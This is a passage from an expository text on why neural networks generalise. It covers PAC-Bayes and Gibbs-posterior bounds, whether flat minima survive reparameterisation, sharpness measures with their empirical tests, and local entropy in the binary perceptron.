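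The description length of a real network is hard to measure. Yang and colleagues split the training labels into blocks and encode each block using a network trained on the earlier ones. They subtract the final network's code length for the labels from the total, and call the difference the prequential regret. They prove that, for networks that nearly fit their data, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small colour images, the correlation between regret and generalisation error exceeded 0.9. This supports claim B less than it seems to, because every block is new data for the network that encodes it, so the regret already partly measures test error. The regret also doesn't measure the volume of any region.

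### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the counting argument from single networks to distributions over settings. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For an error measure between 0 and 1, Maurer and colleagues use a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

E ≤ Ê + √(2ÊC/n) + 2C/n, where C = KL(Q ‖ prior) + ln(2√n/δ).

- **Q** is the distribution from which the learner draws its setting. It can depend on the training data in any way.
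- **E** is the average true error of settings drawn from Q, and **Ê** is their average training error.
- **n** is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from one distribution.
- **KL(Q ‖ prior)** is the divergence from the prior, in natural-log units. The prior must not depend on the training data.
- **δ** is the allowed probability of an unlucky training set, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

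E is the average error of separate draws, not the error of their averaged prediction.

If Q is the prior restricted to a region R, the KL term is ln(1/prior volume of R), which is also the bits-back cost. A learner that picks a region and draws a parameter setting from it therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error when the region is large. This is the closest the theory comes to proving claim B for an individual region.

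### Maurer's theorem for a single draw

People usually deploy one trained network, so a guarantee for a single draw from the posterior is more useful than a guarantee for the average over draws. Maurer (2025) proves a single-draw guarantee for the Gibbs posterior in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*.

Write L̂(w) for the average training error of a setting w, and L(w) for its true error. Let V̂(t) be the prior volume of all settings with a training error of at most t. The function F(w) can be any quantity that depends on w and the training set, and it will later stand for the gap between L̂ and L. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw of w. For every number r,

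F(w) ≤ βr + ln(1/V̂(L̂(w) + r)) + ln M + ln(1/δ).

Here M is the average of e^F over random training sets when w comes from the prior instead of the posterior.

The proof has two steps. The first uses Markov's inequality, which states that a positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with a probability of at most δ. Maurer applies it to

e^(F(w)) × e^(βL̂(w)) × Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the prior average of e^(−βL̂). Relative to the prior, the Gibbs posterior gives each setting the weight e^(−βL̂(w))/Z. This weight exactly cancels the last two factors, so the mean of the whole product is M. Taking logarithms gives

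F(w) ≤ −βL̂(w) − ln Z + ln M + ln(1/δ).

A setting drawn from the posterior has a misleadingly low training error because it depends on the training data. The cancellation makes the problem manageable because a setting drawn from the prior doesn't depend on that data. Its training error is therefore an average of n independent trials, and standard results bound M.

The second step puts a lower limit on Z. Ignore every setting whose training error is above L̂(w) + r. Each remaining setting contributes at least e^(−β(L̂(w) + r)), and their prior volume is V̂(L̂(w) + r), so

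Z ≥ e^(−β(L̂(w) + r)) × V̂(L̂(w) + r).

Taking the negative logarithm and substituting it into the first inequality cancels βL̂(w) and proves the theorem.

To turn this into a bound on test error, Maurer sets F to n × κ(L̂(w), L(w)). The function κ(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far apart two error rates are. For this choice M is at most 2√n when n is at least 8, so

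κ(L̂(w), L(w)) ≤ [βr + ln(1/V̂(L̂(w) + r)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Raising r includes more settings in the volume but adds β for each unit of r. At high temperatures the best choice can be r = 1, which includes every setting and gives a bound of roughly β/n regardless of the data. Once β exceeds n, that bound is useless, and only a large volume of good settings can give a better bound.

### Zero training error

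Suppose the drawn setting makes no training errors. Setting r = 0 removes β from the bound, and κ(0, q) is always at least q, so

L(w) ≤ [ln(1/V̂(0)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

With a prior volume of e^(−100), 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the first term is 100 and the second is ln 4,000, or about 8.3, so the bound is 108.3/10,000, just under 1.1%. This requires only about 4 in 10⁴⁴ random settings to fit the data. The bound rises to about 10% for a volume of e^(−1,000) and about 63% for e^(−10,000), which is worse than guessing between two classes.

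The value e^(−100) comes from Maurer's rough estimate for MNIST, where 10,000 examples can give a test error near 1%. This value makes the theorem plausible for real tasks, but nobody can measure a volume this small by drawing random settings and counting how many fit. Maurer accepts that the bound "seems incomputable".

Random labels are a useful check on the bound. If a coin flip decides each label, any fixed setting fits all n examples with probability 2^(−n), so V̂(0) is 2^(−n) on average. The first term of the bound is then typically about 0.69n, and solving for the error with κ gives at least 50%, as it should. A network may still fit the random labels, but the settings that do so occupy too little volume for the bound to guarantee an error below 50%.

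### Guessing until something fits

The logarithm of the volume also determines how well guess-and-check generalises. This much cruder learner draws parameter settings from the prior until one fits every training example. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that the result is an exact draw from the zero-temperature posterior. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p guesses on average.

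The guesses don't depend on the data, so the learner could list them all before seeing any examples and then take the first one that fits. In effect it chooses among about 1/p hypotheses, however many settings the network has, and the counting argument gives an error of roughly ln(1/p)/n. Since p is the prior volume V̂(0), this matches the main term of Maurer's bound.

One complication is that p depends on the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore use p̃, the probability that a random setting computes the same function as the teacher that supplies the labels. Such a setting fits every possible training set, so p is never below p̃. They prove that a draw has a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

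n > [ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For p̃ = e^(−100), 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this allows an error of 1.11%, almost the same as before.

The result also limits the share of the volume that bad solutions can fill. With the same p̃ and n, settings with an error above 2% make up less than about one part in eight million of the settings that fit the training data, except on a similarly small fraction of training sets. This proves the volume hypothesis for tasks where p̃ is large enough.

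A narrow teacher can make p̃ much larger than the student's total weight count suggests. Suppose every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The teacher has 100 inputs and 5 hidden units, and the student has 1,000 hidden units. To copy the teacher, the student needs the right values for the 500 weights into five of its hidden units and for all 1,000 output weights, which must be zero for the 995 unused units. The 99,500 weights into the unused units can take any value. Only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights need particular values, so ln(1/p̃) is at most 1,500 × ln 16, or about 4,160. Guaranteeing an error below 5% then takes about 83,000 examples, whereas counting every weight would give 5.6 million. The free weights are an extreme case of flat directions, and here they come from the architecture. The guarantee depends on such a narrow teacher existing, which nobody can check for natural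 images.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes a similar argument for functions of true-or-false variables. A learner that chooses uniformly among all the functions that fit its sample does no better than chance on new inputs. If it instead builds random circuits of AND and OR gates until one fits, it can do better than chance, because simple functions have many circuits. For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Berchenko estimates that the target function could need on the order of 350,000 gates. With the constants from the proof filled in, this figure falls to about 58,000 gates, and the guarantee is only 60% agreement on new images.

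The two learners see the same data and differ only in their priors. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random parameters to produce simple functions, rather than a rival explanation.

### Predicting cold test errors from hot samples

Maurer and colleagues found a way to estimate the logarithm of a volume as small as e^(−100), which random guessing can't measure. If you plot the average training error of draws from the Gibbs posterior against β, the area under the curve from 0 to β equals ln(1/Z).

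When β rises slightly, each setting's weight shrinks by a fraction proportional to its training error, so ln Z falls at a rate equal to the average training error of the current draws. Since ln Z starts at 0, its total fall equals the area under the curve of average training error against β. As β goes to infinity, Z approaches V̂(0), so the total area is ln(1/V̂(0)), the term in Maurer's earlier bound. If the average error falls in roughly a straight line from 0.5 at β = 0 to almost 0 at β = 400, the area is about 100, which again gives a test error bound near 1.1% for 10,000 examples.

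At low temperatures, networks fit true and random labels almost equally well, so that end of the curve adds little area in either case. The difference arises at high temperatures, because as the temperature falls, the training error drops early with true labels but stays high much longer with random ones. The training errors of noisy, badly fitting draws can therefore bound the test error of a draw that fits perfectly.

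The experiments used SGLD, the noisy gradient method described earlier, at inverse temperatures β from 0 to 64,000. The networks trained on 8,000 examples to distinguish low digits from high digits on MNIST, and animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with true labels, a network with two hidden layers had a training error of 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. Training error fell more slowly on CIFAR-10, which is harder.

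| Data and network | Test error | Bound | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 5.0% | 8.6% | 0.77 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 5.5% | 13.1% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 17.2% | 22.7% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 17.8% | 28.1% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 9.0% | 20.3% | 0.18 |

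The table gives results for true labels at β = 64,000. With random labels at the same β, the training error of the two-hidden-layer networks fell to about 10% or less, while the bound stayed above 50%. Maurer and colleagues saw the same pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with calibration factors of 0.14 for a three-layer network and 0.17 for VGG-16.

The calibration factors are the weak point. A rigorous bound requires the sampler to come close to the Gibbs posterior. The known guarantees of this would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ even for the smallest network, but the experiments used 0.005 or 0.01. To compensate, Maurer and colleagues trained the same network on random labels, for which the true error is exactly 50%. They found the smallest factor that kept the random-label bound at 50% or more, then multiplied the true-label area by that factor.

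This makes the bound correct on random labels by construction, so its success there is not independent evidence. For true labels, the method assumes that sampling errors distort both areas by the same factor. Maurer and colleagues sketch a justification for linear regression but have none for general networks. The factor of 0.08 for LeNet-5 cuts the measured area by more than 90%, so the close match between 3.2% and 3.8% depends heavily on this assumption.

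The ranking of the networks is better evidence. At β = 1,000, the calibrated bounds already rank the three networks for each data set in the order of their final test errors, although three networks per data set is a small test.

### Total volume, upper bounds and the prior

Maurer's theorem counts every setting with a low enough training error, wherever it lies. In the one-weight example with a broad valley of width 1 and 200 narrow valleys of width 0.01, the valleys have a total prior volume of 0.3, and a draw gets the same bound whether it lands in the broad valley or a narrow one. The theorem therefore shows that draws generalise well on tasks where many settings fit, but it can't show that draws from the broad valley generalise better than draws from the narrow ones.

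The PAC-Bayes bound for a single region is lower when the region is wide, but a higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher error. In the binary perceptron, the dense clusters hold so little of the total volume that a learner drawing only from them has a weaker bound, yet its test error is lower. Without lower bounds, which Maurer lists as future work, we can't rule out that a narrow region generalises just as well as a wide one.

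The bounds also depend on the prior, and can change greatly even when the posterior does not. Suppose we double the range of a uniform prior along each of a million weights, and none of the added settings fits the data. The zero-temperature posterior and the true errors stay the same, but the volume of good settings under the prior, V̂(0), falls by a factor of 2^1,000,000. This adds about 693,000 to ln(1/V̂(0)), which is too much for the bounds to be useful with 10,000 examples.

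### When flatness bounds become vacuous

Prior volume stays the same under a change of coordinates, provided the prior changes with them. Many papers instead measure flatness by curvature, often using the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) examines whether a small trace can guarantee a low test error.

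In a two-layer homogeneous network, multiplying the input of a hidden unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^c. For ReLU units, c is 1, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it changes the trace used to measure flatness, so rescaling can make a solution that generalises badly flatter without improving its predictions. A claim that all solutions with a trace below some fixed threshold generalise can therefore hold only if the threshold is too low for rescaling to bring bad solutions under it.

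Vardhan and colleagues show that such a threshold can exist. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the number of training examples, n, equals the number of input dimensions. Their labels come from a multi-index model, so they depend on the input only through a few directions. In one natural class of bad solutions, the hidden units point away from these directions. Even after the most favourable rescaling, the trace of these solutions is larger than the minimum by a factor of about n^(c/(c+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ReLU units, c = 1, so the factor is roughly 100 with 10,000 examples.

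Ruling out one class of bad solutions doesn't prove that the flattest ones are good. To prove that, Vardhan and colleagues assume that the labels are a sum of functions of single directions, that the network can approximate this sum very closely, and that the labels contain very little noise. Under these assumptions, a solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has an excess test loss that shrinks as a power of n. The noise condition is severe, since the noise has to shrink faster than 1/n if the number of hidden units grows in proportion to n. The guarantee also covers one solution at a time, not the whole set of flattest solutions at once.

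Vardhan and colleagues ran experiments with 500 examples, 100 input dimensions and 5,000 hidden units. When the labels were a sum of five single-direction functions, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every type of unit they tried. With ReLU units and only one relevant direction, the relationship between flatness and test loss was weak. It disappeared when the target had 50 relevant directions, a function that a two-layer network can't approximate well, and the flattest solution had a high test loss. They also cite counter-examples by Wen and colleagues and by Schliserman and colleagues, in which the inputs take only discrete values and some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise.

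## Whether flatness survives a change of coordinates

A ReLU network can be rescaled in a way that changes its trace but not its predictions. This is a problem for claim B as well as for bounds based on the trace. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* raised the objection in 2017, and most later work on flatness responds to it in some way.

### One function, two curvatures

The smallest ReLU network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the first weight is positive, the network computes w₁w₂x for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. With one training example, whose input and correct output are both 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) fit this example perfectly. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives (10, 0.1), which produces the same output for every input.

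| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along w₁ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along w₂ | 1 | 100 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Highest loss if each weight changes by at most 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The curvature falls by a factor of 100 in one direction and rises by a factor of 100 in the other. In a larger network, the same thing happens to all the curvatures within each layer. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent copy whose largest curvature is as high as you like. So we can make the flatter of two networks the sharper one without changing either one's test error. Curvature alone therefore can't determine how well a function generalises.

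Rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat, though. The trace in this example is w₁² + w₂², which is at least 2 when w₁w₂ = 1. This is why Vardhan and colleagues could look for a threshold that bad solutions stay above. The objection refutes the claim that sharp solutions must generalise badly, but the flattest ones may still generalise well.

Ordinary volume also fails as a measure of flatness, because the region of low loss around a minimum can have infinite volume. If the loss stays low in a small square around (1, 1), rescaling by 10 turns that square into a rectangle around (10, 0.1) that is ten times as long and a tenth as wide, with the same area and the same losses. Rescaling again gives another rectangle around (100, 0.01), and so on without end. The rectangles don't overlap, and they all lie in one connected valley, so the valley has infinite area. The same argument works for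 every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all those minima are equally flat.

The curvature along the valley is zero only because we can scale one weight up and the other down without changing the predictor. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 directions like this, one for each unit. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that part of the flatness of a loss surface comes from how the weights represent the predictor, not from the predictor itself.

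### Transforming the prior along with the weights

Maurer grants that the objection seems valid for hypotheses viewed in isolation, but not for hypotheses drawn from a posterior. A posterior needs a prior, and changing the coordinates means transforming the prior as well.

Suppose that, in the earlier model with one weight w and an even prior from 0 to 10, the broad valley lies between 1 and 2 and the narrow one between 9 and 9.01. If we describe the same model with the coordinate u = w⁵, the broad valley is 31 units wide and the narrow one about 329, so the narrow valley becomes the wider of the two. But a prior that is even over w is not even over u, because it puts much more probability on small values of u than an even prior would. It still gives the broad valley a prior volume of 0.1 and the narrow one 0.001, and posterior draws land in each valley as often as before.

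Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) goes to a different point under the same prior, so the preceding argument about changes of coordinates does not cover it. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the prior density at (10, 0.1) is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower than at (1, 1). A posterior draw will therefore almost never come from near the sharp copy at (10, 0.1).

PAC-Bayes bounds can have a similar safeguard. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), such a bound depends on both sharpness and the norm of the weights, and simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. The combination is therefore harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

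Both answers depend more heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior over u from 0 to 100,000, the narrow valley would be more than ten times as probable as the broad one. We can't determine from the loss curve which prior is right. Claim B can therefore only be about width under a stated prior, and whether it is true may depend on the prior we choose.

### Changing each weight in proportion to its size

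Another response is to keep measuring sharpness locally but correct for the size of the weights. Early versions multiplied each layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. This fixes the problem when a whole layer is rescaled, but not when individual units are.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes by up to a given percentage. In the one-unit example, changing each weight by up to 1% raises the output to at most 1.0201 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two have the same adaptive sharpness. In general, if rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, it also multiplies the allowed change by 10, so the perturbed networks compute the same functions as before.

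A classifier's adaptive sharpness can also fall without any change in its predicted labels. Once a network labels every training example correctly, enlarging its output weights makes it more confident and reduces both its loss and its adaptive sharpness. Dividing the outputs for each input by their standard deviation across the classes removes this effect.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness with and without this normalisation. It measured how sharpness relates to test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks in pairs. The correlation is 1 if the sharper network in a pair always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower one, and about 0 if there is no relationship. If Claim B is right, the correlation should be positive.

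| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet photographs | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model | Settings for further training on ImageNet | Not predictive on ImageNet, negative on three altered versions of it |
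| 50 versions of BERT, a pretrained language model | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and similar settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | −0.68 without normalisation |

A lack of variation in test error doesn't explain these results, because errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% for the ImageNet transformers and from about 45% to 95% for the BERT models on one of the language tests. Poor training fits can't explain the CIFAR-10 results either, because Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1% training error. They also checked whether the flattest networks at least generalise well, which the rescaling objection leaves possible, and found no consistent support for that.

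The ResNet results may explain the older positive findings. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of augmentation, the flatter ones had clearly lower test errors, but this relationship did not hold when all the ResNets were compared together. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks. High rates can help when a ResNet learns from scratch, but training CLIP further at high rates can damage features it learned from a much larger data set, and the flatter networks then do worse on altered images.

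Correcting for scale also doesn't settle which kind of sharpness to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks, in which each weight βᵢ of a linear predictor is a product uᵢvᵢ. For suitably normalised inputs, one scale-corrected measure of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|, while the matching worst-case measure equals the largest of them. The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (½, ½, ½, ½), because its sum is 1 rather than 2, but sharper in the worst case, because its largest absolute value is 1 rather than ½.

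The average measure predicts generalisation better when only a few inputs matter for the true pattern, and the worst-case measure does better when all inputs matter equally. In an experiment with 200 networks on a task where 90% of the true weights were zero, a suitable average measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Claim B depends on a link between width and the true pattern, and we can't tell which measure provides that link without knowing the kind of task.

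### Symmetries and tests in transformers

Adaptive sharpness may do badly on transformers because it corrects for only some of their symmetries. A transformer's attention layers compute how much each part of the input affects the others, using scores that depend on the product of two weight matrices. We can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the other. With matrices of width 64, this gives 64², or 4,096, independent directions in which the function stays the same. Most of these directions mix weights together instead of just rescaling each one, so measuring changes as percentages of each weight doesn't correct for them.

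Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, treat all settings related by these symmetries as a single point and measure sharpness in the resulting space. They perturb along the shortest paths (geodesics) in that space, and a first-order approximation to these paths recovers adaptive sharpness. They report that the full measure correlates strongly with generalisation in large vision and language transformers, more so than any measure they had seen. This is good evidence that the symmetries hid a relationship, but to support claim B the correlation would also need to have the same sign across tasks.

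Other corrections use the shape of the Hessian or compare the Hessian with a second matrix. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how evenly the curvature is spread across directions, and reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. At a minimum of the loss, a change of coordinates transforms both matrices in the same way, so its effects cancel.

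But an invariant measure can still be uninformative. If a model fits its data perfectly under squared error, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix on those data are the same up to a constant, so their ratio can't separate good solutions from bad ones. The learning coefficient has a milder version of this problem. It equals ½ all along the valley of the one-unit network, because rescaling changes only the constant factor in the volume. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the sharp and wide minima in the 20-weight example.

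A recent test on a language model again found no reliable link between ordinary sharpness and generalisation. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the WikiText-2 text collection. They tried 25 combinations of settings for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches; another 25 for SGD with momentum, which also carries over part of the previous steps; and 36 for AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With AdamW, sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss, and this negative correlation was strong.

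In tests by Tuci and colleagues, versions of a "sharpness dimension" based on all the curvatures had the most consistent positive correlations with the loss gap across the three optimisers. With learning rate η, a gradient step multiplies a small displacement by |1 − ηh| along a direction with curvature h. The calculation adds the logarithms of these factors from largest to smallest. The dimension is the number added before the total becomes negative, plus a fraction for the one that makes it negative. For example, logarithms of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 add up to 0.2 after two directions and −0.2 after three, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5.

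The sharpness dimension depends on the learning rate, so it describes the training method as well as the region. It also changes under rescaling. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies a displacement in the steepest direction by 0.8 at (1, 1) but by about 9 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent would therefore settle near the first point and move away from the second, which may be why trained networks rarely look like the extreme copies in the rescaling objection.

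### The probability of a whole function

A more radical option is to measure functions instead of individual parameter settings. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) defines P(f) as the probability that a network with random starting weights computes the function f. This is the total prior volume of all settings that compute f, wherever they lie. Rescaling a network doesn't change its function, so it can't change P(f). Among functions that make no training errors, the zero-temperature posterior probability is proportional to P(f).

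They first tried a network with seven binary inputs, which can take 128 combinations of values and so allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They estimated P(f) by drawing 100 million random parameter settings, which works because a small share of the functions are far more probable than the rest. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with a higher P(f) were flatter.

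In the main experiments, networks learned to distinguish low digits from high digits on MNIST, with 500 training images, and cars from cats on CIFAR-10, with 5,000. To get networks that fit these images but generalise to different degrees, Zhang and colleagues added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training set, as Fan and colleagues later did. They compared flatness and log P(f) with accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 test images. Random guessing can't estimate P(f) for these tasks, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

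With plain SGD, log P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy, both for a small network with two hidden layers and for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Flatness also correlated with accuracy, but with much more scatter. When the small network was trained with Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions, the flatness correlation broke down but the log P(f) correlation was almost unchanged. Momentum, Adagrad and RMSProp gave the same result on MNIST, but gradient descent on the full training set preserved both correlations. Adam weakened the flatness correlation less in ResNet-50, so the effect also depends on the architecture or the data.

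Zhang and colleagues also rescaled a network in the middle of training. When they multiplied one layer by 5 and divided the next by 5, sharpness jumped and then quickly fell, while log P(f) stayed the same. With a factor of 5.9, the steep gradients briefly moved the network away from its solution, but it soon returned to nearly the same function. Even without rescaling, sharpness kept falling for hundreds of passes through the data after the network had reached zero training error, although its function had stopped changing.

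These results favour function probability over local flatness, but the two measures use different information. Sharpness depends only on the training loss. For the image tasks, Zhang and colleagues define a function by its labels on both the training and test images, so P(f) also depends on the network's test predictions, though not on whether they are correct. Mislabelling many test images in an irregular way therefore tends to give a network a low P(f). The experiments support the idea that probable functions generalise better on these tasks, but they don't show that wide regions of low training loss generalise better.

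### What claim B has to measure

To hold under rescaling, claim B has to be stated in terms of prior volume. Measuring that volume requires fixing the prior, the training set and the highest loss that still counts as low. It also requires deciding which parameter settings to count together, and each way of doing this has a drawback.

If we count a whole connected region, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same valley and have the same width, as they should. But a connected region can contain very different predictors. In the earlier model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, all the solutions lie on a single line but give different outputs for the input (1, 0). The width of that line can't explain why some of them predict better than others. Grouping settings by function avoids this problem, but it requires predictions on new inputs, and we may be adding up many small, separate regions. We can also count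 only the settings within some distance of a given solution. This separates different parts of a valley, but how we measure distance depends on the coordinates, so we have to fix this measure in advance along with the prior.

We also have to specify which networks we are comparing, since a relationship that holds among ResNets trained with the same augmentation can vanish when we include ResNets trained with different augmentation. A defensible claim would be that, for a given prior and type of task, networks surrounded by more low-loss volume, as measured under the prior, tend to have lower test error than other networks that fit the same data.

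The binary perceptron avoids much of this difficulty. Its weights can only be +1 or −1, so they can't be rescaled, and the number of weights that differ between two solutions is a natural measure of distance.

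## Local entropy: counting the solutions around a solution

The binary perceptron has N weights, each +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. The training set has αN examples, where α is the constraint density. Each example pairs N random inputs of +1 or −1 with a correct output of +1 or −1.

In the simplest version the correct outputs are coin flips, so there is nothing to generalise and we only ask whether any setting fits them all. A given setting gets each output right with probability 1/2, so on average 2^(N(1−α)) of the 2^N settings fit everything. Solutions run out at α ≈ 0.833, the capacity. The average stays above one until α = 1 because a few training sets with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up. Physicists predicted the capacity in 1989, and the proof took more than thirty years. Zhang and Li (2026) report in *State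 Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* that a computer-assisted check has now settled the proof's last numerical conditions.

In the teacher-student setting, the student's true error depends only on the fraction d of weights in which it differs from the teacher:

true error = arccos(1 − 2d) / π.

A student with 10% of its weights wrong misclassifies about 20% of new inputs. Exponentially many weight settings fit the teacher's labels up to α ≈ 1.245, and beyond that only the teacher's own weights do.

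### Neighbours at a given distance

Pick a reference setting w̃, and let 𝒩(w̃, d) be the number of solutions that differ from it in exactly dN weights. The local entropy of w̃ at distance d is

S(d) = (1/N) × ln 𝒩(w̃, d).

With 1,000 weights there are roughly e^198 settings at a distance of 5%, and the local entropy measures how many of them also fit the training data. If e^150 of them do, S(0.05) is 0.15. That is an astronomical number of solutions, but it still amounts to only one neighbour in e^48. If nearly all of them fit, S(0.05) comes close to its ceiling of about 0.198. The ceiling at any distance is H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). (The exact number of settings is nearer e^196, because this formula leaves out factors that stop mattering as N grows.)

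A solution in a dense cluster has positive local entropy at every small enough distance, while an isolated one has no other solutions within some distance of it.

### The empty zone around a typical solution

The teacher is the easiest solution to analyse. Suppose it has a million weights and labels 500,000 examples, so α = 0.5. There are about e^7,907 ways to change 1,000 of its weights, a distance of 0.1%. Each resulting student has a true error of 2.0%, so it fits all 500,000 examples with probability about e^−10,170. The average number of solutions at this distance is therefore about e^−2,263, so in practice there are none.

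The same thing happens at every positive α. For small d, the true error is proportional to √d, while the logarithm of the number of neighbours, per weight, is about d ln(1/d), which shrinks faster as d falls. Close enough to the teacher, the errors therefore rule out every neighbour. At α = 0.5 the calculation excludes other solutions out to about 0.2% of the weights, or two weights in a perceptron with 1,000. Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions are isolated in the same way, and that the teacher differs from them only in its lower generalisation error.

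This shortcut fails with random labels because there is no teacher to start from and the number of solutions is usually far below its average. The isolation of typical solutions remained a prediction from physics until *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, October 2026) proved it for every α. The paper shows that, for some fraction δ and positive constant c, almost always at most a share e^(−c√N) of the solutions have another solution that differs from them in a fraction δ or less of the weights. Part of the reason is that a typical solution classifies on the order of √N examples correctly by such a small margin that changing a single weight can make them wrong.

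### Solutions that algorithms find

A search that changes a few weights at a time should have difficulty finding an isolated solution, because the settings around it fit badly. Yet several simple algorithms solve the random-label problem up to α values between about 0.69 and 0.75, in time almost proportional to N.

Starting from a solution found by one of these algorithms, Baldassi and colleagues changed one weight at a time and accepted only changes that led to another solution. This random walk reached distances proportional to N, which would have been impossible from an isolated solution. The estimated number of solutions at such distances grew exponentially with N. They saw similar behaviour in a multi-layer network with binary weights trained on MNIST, so the finding isn't limited to random inputs or a single layer.

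The standard calculations had missed these solutions because they give every solution equal weight, and the isolated ones are far more numerous.

### Giving more weight to solutions with many neighbours

To find the clustered solutions on paper, Baldassi and colleagues changed the weighting. Each solution w̃ gets a weight proportional to

𝒩(w̃, d)^y,

the number of its neighbours at distance d raised to a power y. At y = 0 all solutions count equally, as they do in the zero-temperature posterior with a uniform prior. As y rises, solutions with many neighbours count for more.

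Suppose a perceptron with 1,000 weights has e^500 ordinary solutions with e^20 neighbours each, and e^100 clustered solutions with e^170 neighbours each. At y = 0, the clustered solutions have only about e^−400 of the total weight. At y = 3, the ordinary solutions have weight e^(500 + 60) = e^560 and the clustered ones e^(100 + 510) = e^610, so the clustered solutions have almost all the weight. With a large y and a small d, the weight concentrates in the densest regions.

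But y can't be raised without limit. As y rises, the weight concentrates on fewer reference solutions, and the logarithm of their number falls. A negative logarithm would mean fewer than one solution. In the calculations by Baldassi and colleagues, the logarithm became negative at every α and d once y was large enough, which showed that one of their assumptions had failed. They therefore used the largest y for which the logarithm was not negative.

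### The replica method

These calculations are meant to describe a typical training set, but the average number of solutions can be far from typical. If 99 training sets in 100 have 10 solutions and the last has a million, the average is about 10,000. Averaging the logarithm of the number and then undoing the logarithm gives about 11, which is close to the typical value. However, the average of a logarithm is very hard to calculate.

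The replica method, from the physics of disordered materials, gets around this. If Z is the number of solutions, then Z^n is the number of ways to choose n solutions, called replicas, to the same training set. The average of Z^n is much easier to find when n is a whole number, so physicists derive a formula for whole n and then apply it as n approaches 0, where (Z^n − 1)/n approaches ln Z. The same method works for a reweighted total.

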